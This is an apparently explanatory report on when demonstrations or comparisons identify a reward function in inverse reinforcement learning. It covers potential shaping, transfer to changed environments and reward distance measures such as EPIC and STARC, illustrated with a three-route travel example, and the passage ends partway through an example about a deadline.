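# Identifying a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons, and what a weak feature map hides

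## Rewards, features and what it means to identify a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and a person normally has to write it. This is easy for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is far from clear what to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from the behaviour of someone who already does the task. Many different rewards can account for the same behaviour, so a method that returns one of them may return the wrong one.

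### Environments, returns and data

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It is the whole decision problem minus the reward, which is also how Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

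G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which works as long as every trajectory ends. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return.

We focus on two kinds of data, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by a person or agent, called the demonstrator, who is pursuing the unknown reward. A comparison is a person's judgment of which of two trajectories is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, relies on comparisons. Demonstrations are often easy to collect, since a car maker can record its customers' driving. Comparisons take more effort from the person, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that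 they can resolve uncertainty about situations the demonstrator never entered.

### Features, weights and three routes

Inferring a separate number for every state and action is hopeless in an environment of any size, so most methods describe situations by a short list of properties. A feature map φ turns each state and action into such a list, and the modelled reward depends on the list alone. In the commonest version it is a weighted sum,

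r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

and the task shrinks to finding the weights w. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known case in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used the result to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the return. A trajectory's feature counts are the discounted sums of each feature along it, and its return is the weighted sum of those counts. Likewise, a policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its expected feature counts. Two policies with equal expected feature counts therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

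From here on, this report uses a small example in which a traveller can take one of three routes to the same place. Each route has four cells, and each cell is road, grass or mud. The features are the three kinds of ground. The traveller's true reward is 0 for a road cell, −1 for grass and −3 for mud, and rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Road | Grass | Mud | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
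| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | −7 |

The return of C, for instance, is 1 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × (−3) = −7. An observer knows the map and the counts but not the three weights. The feature map is as fine as the true reward requires; one that lumped grass and mud together could not distinguish B from C. IRL has also been applied to real route choices. Rawat and Rust report that a team working with Google Maps data used 110 million trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, to their knowledge the largest published use of IRL.

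### The inverse problem and why it is ill-posed

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the machine learning problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour and environment what reward it is pursuing. He had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. According to Arora and Doshi, he also argued that a reward carries over to new settings better than a policy does. A slight change in the effects of actions can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them.

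*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of identifying a reward from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control behaviour, and to economists who in the 1970s tried to infer preferences from decisions such as firms' demand for labour. Econometricians later developed their own version, dynamic discrete choice.

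All of them have to deal with the fact that a constant reward fits any demonstration perfectly. Under such a reward, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's condition for optimality requires the demonstrator's action in each state to do at least as well in the long run as every alternative. This gives a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them with equality. Amin and Singh add that observing the agent in further environments does not rule out the zero reward.

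Many rewards fit the observed trips even after constant rewards are ruled out. A traveller who strictly maximises return takes route A every time. Route A has two more road cells and two fewer grass cells than B, and two more road cells and two fewer mud cells than C. The observer therefore learns only that road is worth at least as much as grass and at least as much as mud. Weights of 0 for road, −3 for grass and −1 for mud, which swap the true values of grass and mud, fit as well as the true weights. If route A is closed, the real traveller takes B, for a return of −3 against −7 for C. A robot given the swapped weights would go through the mud on C, because it values C at −5 and B at −9, even though those weights fit every observed trip perfectly.

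Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer and makes the problem easy to compute. But the behaviour provides no evidence for the chosen reward over the others that fit, so the traveller may have a different one.

### Two models of noisy choice

Strict maximisers are rare, and they are also uninformative. If the traveller takes B even once, strict optimality forces the observer to conclude that A and B are exactly equal in value. Much of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, one who maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Such a demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

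P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then choosing soft-optimally ever after, with later entropy bonuses included, and λ is the weight on the bonus. Every action has some chance, and better ones have more. As λ falls towards zero the demonstrator approaches a strict maximiser; as it grows, the choices approach a coin toss.

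Gleave and Toyer show that when each action has only one possible outcome, as on the three routes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(G), with λ = 1 and no discounting. The traveller's three routes have exp(−1), exp(−3) and exp(−7), or about 0.368, 0.050 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.879 for A, 0.119 for B and 0.002 for C. This simpler formula does not apply when outcomes are random, because it would describe an agent that takes wild risks as though it could control chance.

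Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their models the traveller always chooses the option with the highest total payoff, which includes a small random part that the traveller sees and the observer does not. If the random parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts imply the same distribution of trajectories once their scales match. More observations of the traveller therefore cannot show which account is right, but the choice between them does not matter for inferring the reward. Rawat and Rust find the economists' account more natural, since it is hard to say why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

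For comparisons the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry rule, named after two statisticians. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(G(i)) / (exp(G(i)) + exp(G(j))).

Only the difference between the two returns matters. A person with the traveller's reward would prefer A to B about 88 per cent of the time, B to C about 98 per cent, and A to C more than 99 per cent. In this example the rule is equivalent to soft-optimal choice between two routes. The rule is an assumption about how people answer questions, just as soft-optimality is an assumption about how they act.

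### Identification, and how it differs from having enough data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f. For a reward R, f(R) is everything an observer could learn from that source with unlimited data, such as a policy or a ranking of all trajectories. In the strictest sense, the data identify the reward if f is one-to-one, so that different rewards always produce different data. Rawat and Rust pose the same question when they ask whether one can invert the map from reward to policy.

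Few sources pass so strict a test, and few applications need them to. The useful definition first names an equivalence, which specifies the differences between rewards that don't matter for the application. The data then identify the reward up to that equivalence if f(R₁) = f(R₂) only when R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Amin and Singh count two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant everywhere changes nothing in their setting, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) count as the same reward. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial. They call the confusion of grass with mud experimental, because the right experiment, such as closing route A, removes it. Other applications need other equivalences, including ones that ignore potential shaping, which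 adds a discounted difference of a function of the state to the reward.

Suppose the observer knows the soft-optimal traveller's three route probabilities exactly, and knows that λ = 1. The logarithm of the ratio between two of these probabilities equals the difference in return between the routes. For A and B that difference is 2, and A has two road cells where B has two grass cells, so a road cell must be worth 1 more than a grass cell. For B and C the difference is 4, so a grass cell is worth 2 more than a mud cell. The data therefore identify the weights as (c, c − 1, c − 3), up to the constant c. This rules out the swapped weights. Unlike in the strict case, it also rules out any change of scale, because doubling every weight would raise the probability of A from 0.879 to 0.982.

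The constant c can't be detected from the existing routes because each has four cells, so c adds 4c to every route's score. It can matter when a new route has a different length. Suppose someone opens a shortcut of two cells, both mud. Under the true weights, the shortcut scores −6 and route A scores −1, so the shortcut is a poor choice. With c = −3, the weights become −3, −4 and −6. These reproduce the old route probabilities exactly, but the shortcut now scores −12 and A scores −13, so the shortcut ranks above A.

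Cao and colleagues separate estimating the policy from observed actions and inferring the reward from the policy. The first is ordinary statistics. If the traveller makes 100 trips, there is about an 80 per cent chance that route C never appears, and a straightforward fit would then push the weight on mud towards minus infinity. A few thousand more trips would fix that, but they would not help the observer determine c, because that problem remains even when the probabilities are known exactly.

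### The decisions, in order

Someone who sets out to infer a reward, or to judge one that somebody else inferred, has these things to settle:

1. What the reward is for, and hence which differences between rewards can stay open.
2. What demonstrations in the environment at hand could reveal, even in unlimited number, under the assumed model of the demonstrator.
3. Which feature map to write the reward in.
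4. What to do about features that may be missing, and about situations on which the data place no constraint.
5. Whether to observe behaviour in other environments, under other discount factors or from other demonstrators.
6. Whether to ask for comparisons, and between which trajectories.
7. How much the answer depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator, and what happens to it if that model is wrong.
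8. How to act when more than one reward still fits.

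## Deciding how much of the reward has to be recovered

The reward's intended use comes first on that list because it determines how much of the reward has to be recovered. A robot that only has to choose among routes A, B and C can use any weights that rank A first. A planner who expects new roads to be built needs to know more about the traveller. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test for any data source and any use.

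### Sorting rewards into groups

A data source f sorts all possible rewards into groups whose members would produce exactly the same data. A use sorts rewards in the same way. It is a function g that takes a reward and returns whatever somebody wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. Two rewards share a group if g returns the same result for both. The data suffice when every group of the data source f lies inside a single group of g:

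f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Skalse and colleagues call the first grouping the ambiguity of the data and the second the ambiguity tolerance of the use. The table below uses the three routes and two travellers to show how the two are related. One traveller is a strict maximiser who would use every route tied for best, and only ever takes A. The other is soft-optimal with λ = 1.

| Data | Best of A, B and C | Best route if A closes | Best route if the two-cell mud shortcut opens |
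|---|---|---|---|
| Strict traveller | enough | not enough | not enough |
| Soft-optimal traveller | enough | enough | not enough |

The strict traveller's group includes both the true and the swapped weights, which rank B and C differently. All weights in the soft-optimal traveller's group, (c, c − 1, c − 3), rank B above C, but those with c below −2.5 rank the shortcut above A.

If an observer can compute object Y from object X, then Y carries no more information about the reward than X does. A proof that X is too ambiguous for some use therefore applies to Y as well.

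### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Listing the members of a group is rarely possible, so Skalse and colleagues describe a group by the changes that turn one member into another. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state s′. In the table, E is the average over next states under the environment's transition probabilities.

| Change from R₁ to R₂ | Definition | What stays the same |
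|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some function Φ of the state | the ranking of all policies, whatever the transition probabilities |
| Positive scaling | R₂ = kR₁, with k > 0 | the ranking of all policies, whatever the transition probabilities |
| Redistribution over next states | E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a | the ranking of all policies under the present transition probabilities |
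| Optimality-preserving change | E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for some function Ψ, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁ | the optimal policies under the present transition probabilities |

Potential shaping can make a reward function look very different. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a town, for a reward of 1, or go to an inn, for 0, and then from the inn to the town, for 2. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it beats the direct trip. Now give the inn a potential Φ of −10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The reward for going to the inn drops by 9, to −9, and the reward for leaving it rises by 10, to 12. The detour is still worth −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8, and the direct trip is still worth 1. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every trajectory that starts in s₀ and either never ends or ends in a state with potential 0, so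 it can't affect a choice between those trajectories.

Shaping also explains why the soft-optimal traveller's choices don't determine the constant c. Each of the three routes has four cells, so every point on them is a fixed number of cells from the end. Adding c to every cell is therefore the same as shaping with a potential of −c times the number of cells left. This equivalence fails when the two-cell shortcut is included, because the starting point is then both four cells and two cells from the end. Shaping would add 4c to the shortcut too and preserve the ranking, but the weights add only 2c, so the ranking can change.

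Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected reward. If an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, rewards of 3 and 1 are interchangeable with 0 and 4, since both average 2. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value.

An optimality-preserving change is much less constrained. Ψ acts as a new set of values for the states. The best actions must achieve those values exactly, and every other action can fall short by any positive amount. Swapping the weights on grass and mud preserves optimality as long as all three routes are open, because A stays best and only B and C swap ranks.

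Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of shaping, scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. They also prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving change.

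### Computing a policy for the same environment

Optimising a learned reward in the environment where it was learned is the least demanding of the common uses. Skalse and colleagues show that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The same is true of a Boltzmann-rational policy, which uses the same exponential formula but values each action as though all later choices would be optimal. Neither shaping nor redistribution affects the ranking of policies, so any reward that fits the policy gives the right ranking. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite environments to very general spaces of states and actions, where the reward is also determined up to shaping and changes to situations that never occur.

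The ambiguity of IRL is therefore less alarming than the number of fitting rewards suggests. A robot that maximises a learned reward can even do better than the behaviour the reward was learned from. The soft-optimal traveller averages a return of about −1.25 because some trips use B or C, while a robot that maximises any of the fitting rewards takes A every time and gets −1.

Strict maximisers reveal less about the reward. Their behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy if they use every action that is tied for best. If they don't, the constant reward again fits their behaviour. Even when they do, their behaviour is not enough to rank the other policies, except in environments with one state and two actions or in special cases such as a tie between all actions. Skalse and colleagues point out that this matters in practice, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best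 policy. If a robot with the swapped weights fails to find A, it will take C, the worst of the three routes.

### Planning after the environment changes

People often learn a reward in order to use it somewhere new, for example on a real robot after training in a simulator. The results are much worse in that case. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities during learning and τ₂ those during use. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that for any true reward R₁ and any target numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by redistribution under τ₁, and whose expected value under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ. If the data are the same for rewards that differ only by redistribution, the learned reward can therefore have any expected value under τ₂ at the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities changed. This applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational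 and soft-optimal policies, and to anything else that can be computed from the expected returns of actions.

For each changed action, the proof solves two equations, one for the average reward during learning and one for the average afterwards. Suppose an action leads to place x or place y with probability 0.5 each during learning, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. The true reward is 0 for both places. A learned reward of 500 for x and −500 for y also averages 0 during learning, so it fits perfectly. Afterwards it averages 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

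The example also suggests a partial defence, because a small change in the probabilities can do much damage only if the rewards are huge. If the observer has good reason to think that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average in this example can be wrong by at most 0.4. However, the theorem does not allow such a limit, and the data do not provide one.

Skalse and Abate use a robot on a slippery grid to illustrate the problem. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left,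 and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. If the floor dries and the robot stops slipping, it will go right to maximise the first reward but left to maximise the second.

Theorem 4.2 requires that the reward can vary with the next state, and that it can differ for the same next state depending on the action that led there. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution alone cannot change it, and the theorem no longer applies. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on the case. For example, a traveller who risks slipping off a path probably cares about landing in the mud, which is a matter of the next state.

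Even then, transfer isn't safe. Skalse and Abate note that shaping and redistribution can combine to add γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to a reward that depends only on state and action. The expectation uses the old transition probabilities, so the added term is no longer harmless when they change. This ambiguity is milder, since it leaves one number per state undetermined (the free value function of a soft-optimal policy) and no longer an arbitrary number per action, and the shortcut is a failure of this kind.

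Under the milder ambiguity, a learned reward can sometimes be used in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments with slightly different transition probabilities. With two experts in sufficiently different environments, their conditions cover any change in those probabilities. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a reward learned from two experts transfers to one particular new environment.

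Changing the discount factor also causes trouble, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. The two rewards were indistinguishable at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8, the detour to the inn is worth 1.6 under the original rewards, still more than the direct trip. Under the shaped rewards it is worth −9 + 0.8 × 12 = 0.6, so the direct trip looks better. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

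### Reading the reward as what the agent wants

Sometimes the aim is to learn what a person or an animal wants, with no intention of optimising the reward. Skalse and Abate mainly have this use in mind. They contrast it with imitation, where a reward that misrepresents the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable if it helps reproduce the behaviour.

For this use, even shaping can mislead. Someone who read the shaped rewards in the inn example would think that the traveller hates going to the inn (−9) and loves leaving it (12), though the original rewards for those steps were 0 and 2. Both versions make the detour worth 0.8 more than the direct trip, and the data can support that kind of claim. The data usually can't support a claim about the reward for a single step, unless something other than behaviour, such as a well-chosen feature map, rules out shaping.

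Some preferences never show up in behaviour, even across all possible transition probabilities. Suppose a bus goes to one of two towns, and the passenger can't influence which. One passenger gets a reward of 1 in the first town and 0.5 in the second, another gets the reverse, and neither gets anything from any other step. Both gain from every ride whatever the odds, so they rank all policies identically, even though they hope for different towns. Skalse and Abate use such a pair of rewards to show that two rewards can rank policies identically in every environment and still disagree about lotteries over trajectories. Only shaping and positive scaling preserve agreement about all such lotteries. To find out which town a passenger prefers, one would have to offer a choice between them.

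### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Researchers who test an IRL method often write the true reward themselves, and they need to measure how far the recovered reward is from it. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure. The weights (−3, −4, −6) fit the soft-optimal traveller perfectly, yet their Euclidean distance from the true weights (0, −1, −3) is about 5.2. The swapped weights (0, −3, −1) are only about 2.8 away, although they send the traveller through the mud when A closes.

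Another option is to train a policy on the recovered reward and see how well the policy performs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and can make a good reward look bad because the training failed, or a bad reward look good because its errors concern options that the policy never needs. The swapped weights are an example of the second problem while A is open.

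A better distance ignores harmless differences between rewards. For the three routes, comparing returns is enough. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards' returns on A, B and C, and define the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. The weights (−3, −4, −6) are then at distance 0 from the true reward, and the swapped weights are at distance 0.65. If the shortcut opens and is included in the comparison, the first distance rises from 0 to 0.51. Two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and far apart in another, so a distance means little unless we know which environments it covers.

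Correlating returns breaks down when journeys start in different places, because shaping then shifts some returns more than others. Gleave and colleagues' own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping first. It replaces each reward by

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from chosen distributions. If shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by Φ(s), it lowers the average reward of leaving s by the same amount, and the two cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that a remainder, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], can survive. It is a constant, so it does no harm in the last step, which applies the correlation formula above to the adjusted rewards over a chosen set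 of transitions.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, which suits someone who doesn't know in which environment the reward will be used. Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising the wrong reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) of true return. D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows when the chosen transitions poorly cover those the optimal policies visit. The bound also holds for new transition probabilities, but it is loose. If rewards have about the same size everywhere, no policy can lose more than 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), so even with K = 1 the bound is informative only when D is below 1/8.

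Their experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, rewards learned from numerical labels and from comparisons were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. New policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward together, produced rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78. The policies from that joint training copied the behaviour well, scoring −5.4 and −5.1. But the rewards were not usable on their own, and new policies trained from scratch on them scored −27 and −31.

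EPIC can also miss errors. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and almost 0 on transitions from an expert, because both rarely went near the spot. It rose to 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages also include transitions that can't happen, where a learned reward was not trained and may take any value. Its alternative, DARD, draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities.

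Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and remove redistribution as well. Their family of distances replaces R by a standard form, for example

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, and the average uses the real transition probabilities. It then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. It also bounds the worst possible loss from both above and below, as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC gives neither bound in this sense. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual losses was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

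STARC distances depend on the environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because one can compute the distance with the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. This requires at least being able to sample from them. A low STARC distance in the training environment is no evidence of safe transfer, since the two rewards on the slippery grid are at distance 0 there but are opposites on the dry one. Estimates from samples can also be poor. In a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 but was estimated at about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true reward, though the estimates still ranked the candidates correctly.

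Outside such tests the true reward is usually unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This can expose a method that went wrong on its own. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the methods learned from the same demonstrations, because they may all favor simple rewards and choose the same wrong one from the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

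## What demonstrations in one environment reveal

With unlimited demonstrations from one environment, an observer learns the demonstrator's policy exactly, at least in the states the demonstrator visits, and can count how often each action leads to each next state. To infer anything more about the reward, the observer must assume something about how the demonstrator chooses actions. To see how much such an assumption reveals without a feature map, suppose that each of the twelve cells on routes A, B and C has its own unknown reward, so the observer can no longer assume that two road cells are worth the same.

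### Inequalities and equations

The strict maximiser takes A on every trip, so the observer learns only that the four rewards on A add up to at least as much as those on B and at least as much as those on C. If we drew each of the twelve rewards at random from the same distribution, A would be best one time in three. The observer can therefore rule out only two thirds of the candidate reward functions, however many trips they watch.

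The soft-optimal traveller's route probabilities give two equations instead. The rewards on A add up to 2 more than those on B, and the rewards on B add up to 4 more than those on C. Each equation removes one dimension from the twelve-dimensional space of possible rewards, which an inequality doesn't do, so ten directions stay free. One of them adds the same constant to all twelve cells. The other nine move reward between cells of the same route, three for each route. For example, the first cell of A could be worth 1,000 and the second −1,000, and the traveller would behave the same way.

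Strict optimality constrains the reward just as weakly in other environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward for the present state is then the same for every action, so the condition requires only that the demonstrator's action lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action would. If the reward can also depend on the action, no amount of strictly optimal behaviour can rule out a reward of 1 for the observed action in every state and 0 for everything else. This reward, a version of an example from Cao and colleagues, merely restates the policy.

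### One free number for every state

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues describe the whole set of rewards that fit, in a single formula. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onwards under soft-optimal choice, entropy bonuses included. It satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where the sum runs over the available actions. The sum is also the denominator of the choice probabilities, so P(a | s), which we now write π(a | s), equals exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives

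λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], the reward must be

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V. The theorem is that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

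To check this, we define r by the formula with an arbitrary v. Then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for V gives λ log Σ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation that defines the soft-optimal values for r. This solution is unique when γ is below 1. If two solutions had a largest gap of d, discounting would limit the gap to γd everywhere, so d must be 0. Hence v is the value function for r, and π is the soft-optimal policy.

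The earlier trip to the town, directly or by way of the inn, illustrates the formula. The direct trip was worth 1 and the detour 1.8, and the town, where the trip ends, has value 0. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal traveller goes directly with probability 0.31 and by the inn with probability 0.69. Each row below reproduces these probabilities.

| v(start) | v(inn) | Direct trip | Going to the inn | Inn to town |
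|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.17 | 12 | 1 | −9 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 1.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The top row has the true rewards. The second row has the shaped rewards from before, which appear to penalize going to the inn heavily. Choosing a different v is the same as applying potential shaping.

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves an ambiguity of n unknowns. In the twelve-cell example, the traveller takes steps from ten places (the starting point and the first three cells of each route), which matches the ten free directions. In an environment that never ends, adding c/(1 − γ) to every v adds c to every reward, so the common constant is one of the n directions.

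The policy determines the difference in Q between two actions in the same state, λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)). This difference combines immediate reward with the value of later states. An observer can separate the two only if both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, because the v terms then cancel. For example, an observer can learn how much a driver prefers paying a toll by card to paying in cash, since both lead to the same road, but not how much the driver likes that road.

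The third row of the table sets v to 0 everywhere, so the reward is just λ log π(a | s). Under this reward, the traveller never looks ahead and simply likes the road to the inn better. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations is equivalent to a standard form of IRL restricted to rewards of this kind. Kang reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial IRL. With deterministic transitions, even if training succeeds perfectly, the method's score recovers log π(a | s), which the observer could have computed from the policy. Splitting that score into a reward and a value function requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

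Under that assumption, the immediate reward is the same for every action in a state, so λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) equals γ times the difference between the expected values of the next states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With deterministic transitions, demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds with random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. On the three routes, only the three first cells are linked, so the assumption doesn't help.

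*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test for reward changes that demonstrations cannot reveal. Adding h to the reward leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged exactly when, in every visited state, all of the demonstrator's actions have equally good long-run results judged by h alone. The theorem applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and allows the reward to differ from step to step. The paper's results also cover continuous quantities, such as a robot's position and speed.

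### The economists' version

Economists had worked out the extent of this ambiguity two decades earlier. Previous work had shown that behaviour does not identify choice models with a hidden random payoff. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that the missing information is exactly the discount factor, the distribution of the random payoff, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. For each choice of these, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data, and the sets given by different choices fit equally well.

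The payoffs of the reference action, one for each state, correspond to the n free numbers in Cao and colleagues' formula. The other two items are additional to these numbers, because the formula takes γ and λ as known and assumes a particular form of noise. Magnac and Thesmar point to a known result that any model of a forward-looking agent has an equivalent in which the agent doesn't look ahead, as in the third row of the table. Behaviour alone therefore can't show how patient the traveller is. An observer can estimate the discount factor only by adding assumptions, for example that an action has the same current value in two particular situations.

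They also considered a population with two types of people whom the observer can't tell apart. The data then barely restrict the behaviour of one of the types, and the ambiguity grows. They found that the ambiguity shrinks again if the types' payoffs differ only by a constant, and only until some date.

Economists usually solve this problem by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. Kang shows that this is enough because v is then the only unknown in Cao and colleagues' formula for the anchor, which becomes a linear equation with a single solution. That v then gives the rewards of all other actions. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacing it, since the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification.

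Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, which doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is right as long as the environment stays the same, but the recovered rewards still depend on the anchor. The last row of the table sets the direct trip and the step from the inn to 0, which makes going to the inn appear to be worth 0.8. Setting these anchors to their true values of 1 and 2 gives 0 instead. Choosing 0 for convenience only selects one row of the table, without adding the information about the reward that a measured anchor would, and the choice can cause errors when the transition probabilities change.

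### What a deadline adds

Demonstrations don't always leave a free number for every state. The formula that gives this result assumes that the demonstrator always behaves the same way in the same state, and people with a deadline don't. Suppose a traveller starts in village X and has two days. Each day the traveller stays put or moves to the other village, Y. Staying in X is worth 1, while leaving X, staying in Y and leaving Y are each worth 0. There is no discounting, and λ = 1.

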